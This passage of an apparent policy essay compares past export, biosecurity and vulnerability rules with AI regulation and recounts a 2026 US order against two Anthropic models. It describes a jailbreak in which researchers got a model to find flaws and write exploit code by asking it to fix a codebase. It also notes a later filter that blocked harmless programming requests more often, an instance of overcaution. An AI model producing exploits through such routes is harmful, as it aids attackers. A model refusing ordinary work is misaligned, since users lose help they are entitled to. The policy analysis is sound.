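If regulators applied the 1995 rule to AI, they would have to set a threshold above the ability of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and below the ability that a particular dangerous use requires. If open-weight models already had that ability, restricting newer models would not prevent that use. The analogy is weaker for measurement, because a computer had one official speed, while a new model may be far ahead of open-weight models in hacking and level with them in biology. A regulator would therefore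 need a separate threshold for each danger.

### The foreign availability test

American export rules also include a formal procedure for arguing that a control has become pointless. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, in force in June 2026, sets four criteria. The item must actually be available to a country, come from a source outside the United States, be of comparable quality, and be available in large enough quantity to make the control ineffective.

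After the government refuses a licence application, the company has 90 days to submit evidence of foreign supply, such as foreign catalogues, photographs or eyewitness statements. The Secretary of Commerce decides within four months of the start of the assessment. If the Secretary agrees with the company, the government approves the licence or removes the control, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse or the president overrides the decision on national security grounds. After an override, the president must negotiate with the supplier's government to end the foreign supply.

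This test tracks what a buyer can get, so it comes close to measuring the access gap. Its main weakness in practice is that it has been neglected. The 2026 text still refers to review by CoCom, the Cold War body that coordinated Western export controls until it closed in 1994. It also still lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as controlled countries, although they are now members of NATO. By 2002, the Commerce Department had not carried out a foreign availability study of semiconductors for 15 years.

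The test would also work oddly for AI. Quantity matters for hardware because a foreign factory that makes ten supercomputers a year can't supply a whole army, but one open-weight release can supply everyone who has the chips to run it. Comparable quality would be much harder to establish, because a foreign model might match an American one on most tests and still lack the ability that worried the government. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on average, so the gap might close before officials had decided whether it existed.

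### The retreat on encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, the US government classified encryption tools as munitions and limited the key length of the products companies could export, as New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* recounts. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* gives the general limit for commercial products as 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the government's own 56-bit standard for unclassified data allowed 65,536 times as many keys as a 40-bit product.

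The limit took little account of what people could get elsewhere. Foreign companies sold strong encryption, and American software firms complained that it was impractical to make a weak version for export and a strong one for customers at home. Computers were also becoming fast enough to break the shorter keys. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At the same speed, a comparable search for a 40-bit key would have taken about three seconds.

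The US government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. In October 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's rules, and allowed exports with 56-bit keys if the manufacturer promised to develop within two years a way for the authorities to obtain a spare key ("key recovery"). In 1998 it dropped that condition. From January 2000, companies could export encryption with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

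Some courts had also turned against the controls. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed with a lower court that the rules unconstitutionally restrained speech, because they covered source code, the text in which programmers write software. Other courts upheld the controls, and the outcome generally depended on whether judges saw the code as a way to express ideas or as a working device.

Kapoor and Narayanan are right that this history is a warning about controls on software, but encryption differs from AI in two important ways. Encryption mainly protects its users, so its spread made banking and online shopping safer. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen would not protect people by becoming more common. A competent programmer could also write a strong encryption program from a published description, whereas training a leading AI model takes expensive chips. The constitutional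 argument may not apply to AI either, since no one can read a model's billions of numerical weights as an explanation of anything.

### Chips and weights

A technology is much easier to control when it has a physical bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan base much of their case against nonproliferation on the claim that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests AI does have a bottleneck further up the supply chain. Making advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Export restrictions already apply to those made by the Dutch company ASML. A government could monitor the factories as well as the chips. The paper calls the nuclear parallel suggestive but imperfect, and warns that export controls would lose their leverage if production became less concentrated.

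Both views can be right because, as Toner points out, chip controls work much better when the target is the frontier than when it is a fixed level of capability. Once an ability exists in downloadable weights, it spreads by copying. A trillion-parameter model stored in 500 gigabytes would take about 67 minutes to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second, whereas supercomputers and uranium can't be copied at all. The history of computer clusters is also a reason for caution about chip controls, because people who can't buy the best hardware may get far with a lot of ordinary hardware.

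### Satellite images

An American company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to operate a satellite that photographs the Earth. For years, officials attached special conditions to licences when a satellite could take unusually detailed images, which might reveal troop movements or military sites. In 2020, the department replaced this approach with three tiers based on whether comparable images were already available:

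- Tier 1 covers satellites whose data is substantially the same as data available from sources outside the American licensing system, such as foreign companies. These have the fewest restrictions.
- Tier 2 covers satellites whose data is comparable only to that of other American licensees. The government can order these companies to limit their operations temporarily, for example during a military crisis.
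- Tier 3 covers satellites that produce something new. The government can also attach temporary conditions to these licences, for one year at first and normally for no more than three.

The tiers take into account both demonstrated and deployed capability. A company that achieves something new faces the strictest restrictions, which relax as competitors catch up or when the time limit expires. Officials don't have to guess what resolution will be sensitive in five years. In August 2023, the department removed 39 temporary conditions from Tier 3 licences.

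The method still depends on somebody checking the market and updating the limit. A 1996 law bars American companies from selling images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. Officials kept the limit at two metres until 2020, although foreign companies had sold much sharper images for years. They then changed it to 40 centimetres.

The tiers, if applied to hacking ability, would probably have put Mythos Preview in Tier 3 when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. If open-weight models trail by six to seven months on hacking, as Barry estimates, Mythos Preview would have moved to Tier 1 before the first year of conditions ended. That would fit Toner's adaptation buffer well, since defenders would get a head start and the restriction would end once it no longer protected anyone.

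However, satellites are much easier to compare than AI models, because resolution is a number and a regulator can look at two photographs of the same airfield. Satellites are also few, expensive and visible from the ground, and their operators can stop taking pictures of a particular area. A developer can similarly restrict a model it hosts, but not weights that people have downloaded. Comparable images from abroad make an American restriction less useful, but the images can still do harm. If a foreign company released a model that could help people make pathogens, a Tier 1 label would correctly reflect the limits of American control but would be dangerously misleading about the risk.

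### Experiments judged by what they could produce

Regulators of pathogen research have come closest to acting before a dangerous capability is demonstrated. In 2011, two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human infection. The US government responded in 2012 with a policy on "dual use research of concern". It required a review of federally funded experiments that involved any of 15 dangerous agents or toxins and could have any of seven effects, such as making a disease more harmful or a vaccine less effective.

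A list of agents is easy to apply but can miss an unlisted virus that an experiment makes dangerous. A framework introduced in 2017 therefore based review on expected results, requiring extra review for research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. In 2023, Congress's auditors found that the framework gave funding agencies no standard for deciding what was reasonably anticipated. Two careful officials could therefore disagree about whether the same proposal needed review.

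A policy published in May 2024 combined the two approaches, with one category for listed agents and another for potential pandemic pathogens. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The term covers work that makes an infectious agent more harmful or more transmissible and that could have serious consequences for society. The office missed the deadline in September 2025. Until a replacement takes effect, the status of a borderline experiment depends largely on how the funding agency interprets the order.

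This approach suits irreversible harms, but it requires reviewers to predict the results of experiments that scientists run because they don't know what will happen. A definition broad enough to catch every dangerous experiment could also stop routine vaccine research.

The prediction problem is harder for AI developers. A virologist who changes a few genes in a known virus can say which properties might change, but a developer who trains a larger general-purpose model may expect it to improve at almost everything without knowing which dangerous skill will appear first. Enforcement also differs. Most of the American policy works through federal grants, so a university that breaks the rules can lose its funding, but the leading AI companies don't depend on grants. The dangerous product of an AI laboratory is also a file, whereas pathogen laboratories have walls, air filters and stocks of physical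 samples that an inspector can examine.

### Severe flaws and exploited flaws

Cybersecurity officials have used both demonstrated danger and actual attacks as reasons to act on software flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System gives a flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. Its basic score reflects how easily someone could attack the flaw, what access they would need, and how much damage they could do. It doesn't depend on whether anyone has used the flaw in an attack.

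The other approach is the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency started in November 2021. The agency adds a flaw to the catalogue when the flaw has an official identification number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. Civilian federal agencies must then repair it by a deadline. When the catalogue began, the standard deadline for recently identified flaws was two weeks.

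The agency introduced the catalogue because severity scores alone were a poor guide to which flaws to fix first. Attackers had used less than 4% of known flaws, and some of those had only moderate scores. An attacker can combine two moderate flaws, using one to get into a computer and the other to take control of it.

Suppose an office finds 1,000 flaws and can repair 50 a week. Four hundred have high scores. Attackers are using 14, including nine with high scores. (The share attackers are using is close to the 1.4% exploited in 2026, but the other numbers are invented.) If the office repairs only flaws with high scores, it will take eight weeks to finish and still miss five that attackers are using. If it starts with the flaws in the catalogue, it can repair all 14 in the first week and use the remaining 36 repairs on the most severe of the rest.

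The catalogue's obvious drawback is that it lists a flaw only after someone has been attacked through it. When the agency launched the catalogue, 42% of exploited flaws had come under attack on the day they became public. The catalogue therefore did not replace an earlier order that required federal agencies to fix severe flaws on internet-connected computers, whether or not attackers had exploited them. The security industry also has a scoring system that estimates how likely a flaw is to be exploited in the next 30 days. It can draw attention to a flaw before the evidence is complete, but its forecasts may be wrong.

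A similar list for AI would work best for frequent, limited harms such as fraud, where each case helps to prevent others. It would work less well for pathogens, where the first entry could be an epidemic. A software flaw also has an identification number and usually a patch that protects customers who install it. There is no such patch for an AI model's ability to write persuasive fraudulent emails, because the model uses the same ability to write honest ones.

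### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after Anthropic released them. Both share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the order as the first export control to target specific AI models.

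The order barred every foreign national from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on nationality.

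A demonstration had prompted the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. The researchers had essentially asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. The model identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

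Anthropic argued that this was a minor finding. The flaws were simple, and in its first statement the company described them as already known. Three weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same task. All the models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write code to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic added that the method was narrow because it unlocked only one borderline behaviour. Despite thousands of hours of testing, it said, nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak for Fable 5, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviours.

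This argument about marginal risk is convincing for the specific flaws in the Amazon report. If a small, older model could do the same work, suspending Fable 5 kept very little from an attacker. Mowshowitz made a similar point in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, where he considered it obvious that people could ask the model to fix their code. But the comparison doesn't establish what a persistent attacker could have got from Fable 5 by the same route, which mattered more for a model with Mythos's abilities behind its safeguards. The test results also come from Anthropic, which was losing business because of the order. The government never published its reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether it had stronger evidence.

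Most of Anthropic's comparisons would not have counted under the foreign availability test, because American companies make every model it named except Kimi K2.7. That model matched Fable 5 on one task, which does not show that it was comparable in quality overall. The satellite tiers would have raised the same difficulty. Officials would have had to decide whether they were restricting a new model or an existing ability.

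The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that these were more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. On 30 June, after 18 days, it removed the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. If the old safeguards were already that good, the order's main practical result was a stricter filter against something other models would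 do anyway. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to new models and more help testing them.

The order had no published threshold, so neither Anthropic nor its competitors could tell what would trigger another one. Anthropic had complained that suspending models over such a narrow finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government did it to every company. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

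Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a severity score for jailbreaks, similar to the score for software flaws. Its draft has four criteria: how much more the jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The Amazon finding would score low for capability gain, since weaker models could do the same, but probably high for ease of use. The draft doesn't settle how much each criterion should count or who should do the scoring, which matters because a developer whose product is about to be suspended has a strong reason to give a low score.
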